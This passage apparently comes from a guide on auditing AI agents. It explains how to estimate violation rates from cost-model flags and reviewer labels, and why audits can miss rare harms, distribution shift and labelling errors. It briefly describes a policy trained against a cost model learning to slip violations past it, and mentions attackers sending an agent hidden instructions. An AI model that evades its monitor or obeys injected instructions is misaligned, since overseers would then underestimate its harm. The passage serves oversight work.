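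Reusing the cost model's measured error rates is risky once a policy has been trained against it. In the example, the cost model caught 6 of 18 violations and raised 4 false alarms on 482 harmless trajectories. If further policy training lowered the share of violations it caught from 33% to 10%, a flag rate of 2.0% would mean that 12.8% of trajectories contained violations, but the old error rates would give an estimate of 3.6%.

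Fiedler found that a judge's error rates differed between models even without any training against the judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, 1 − α − β was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the more accurate one look worse, with apparent confidence. Each audit therefore has to use trajectories from the policy developers intend to release. If they retrain that policy on the reviewers' findings, they need a new sample.

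### What an audit can miss

A harm that occurs in one trajectory out of 10,000 has a 4.9% chance of appearing in a sample of 500 trajectories. If it does 1,000 units of damage, it adds 0.1 to the average cost, which is the email agent's entire budget. Counting violations also gives this harm the same weight as any other violation. Developers can search for such cases with tasks designed to be difficult, but the results don't measure how often the harm would occur in ordinary use.

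A random sample represents only the conditions under which developers collected it. An agent tested on inboxes may behave differently after it gains access to a calendar, or when attackers start sending it messages with hidden instructions. Repeating the audit on real use would detect some of these changes, but only after the agent had started acting under the new conditions.

The reviewers' labels can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and leave disagreement between people for later work. If reviewers miss a quarter of violations and raise no false alarms, an estimate of 3.6% corresponds to a true rate of 4.8%. Under the same assumptions, finding no violations in 300 trajectories gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the true rate instead of 1%. A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes, but neither can label a harm that hasn't happened yet.
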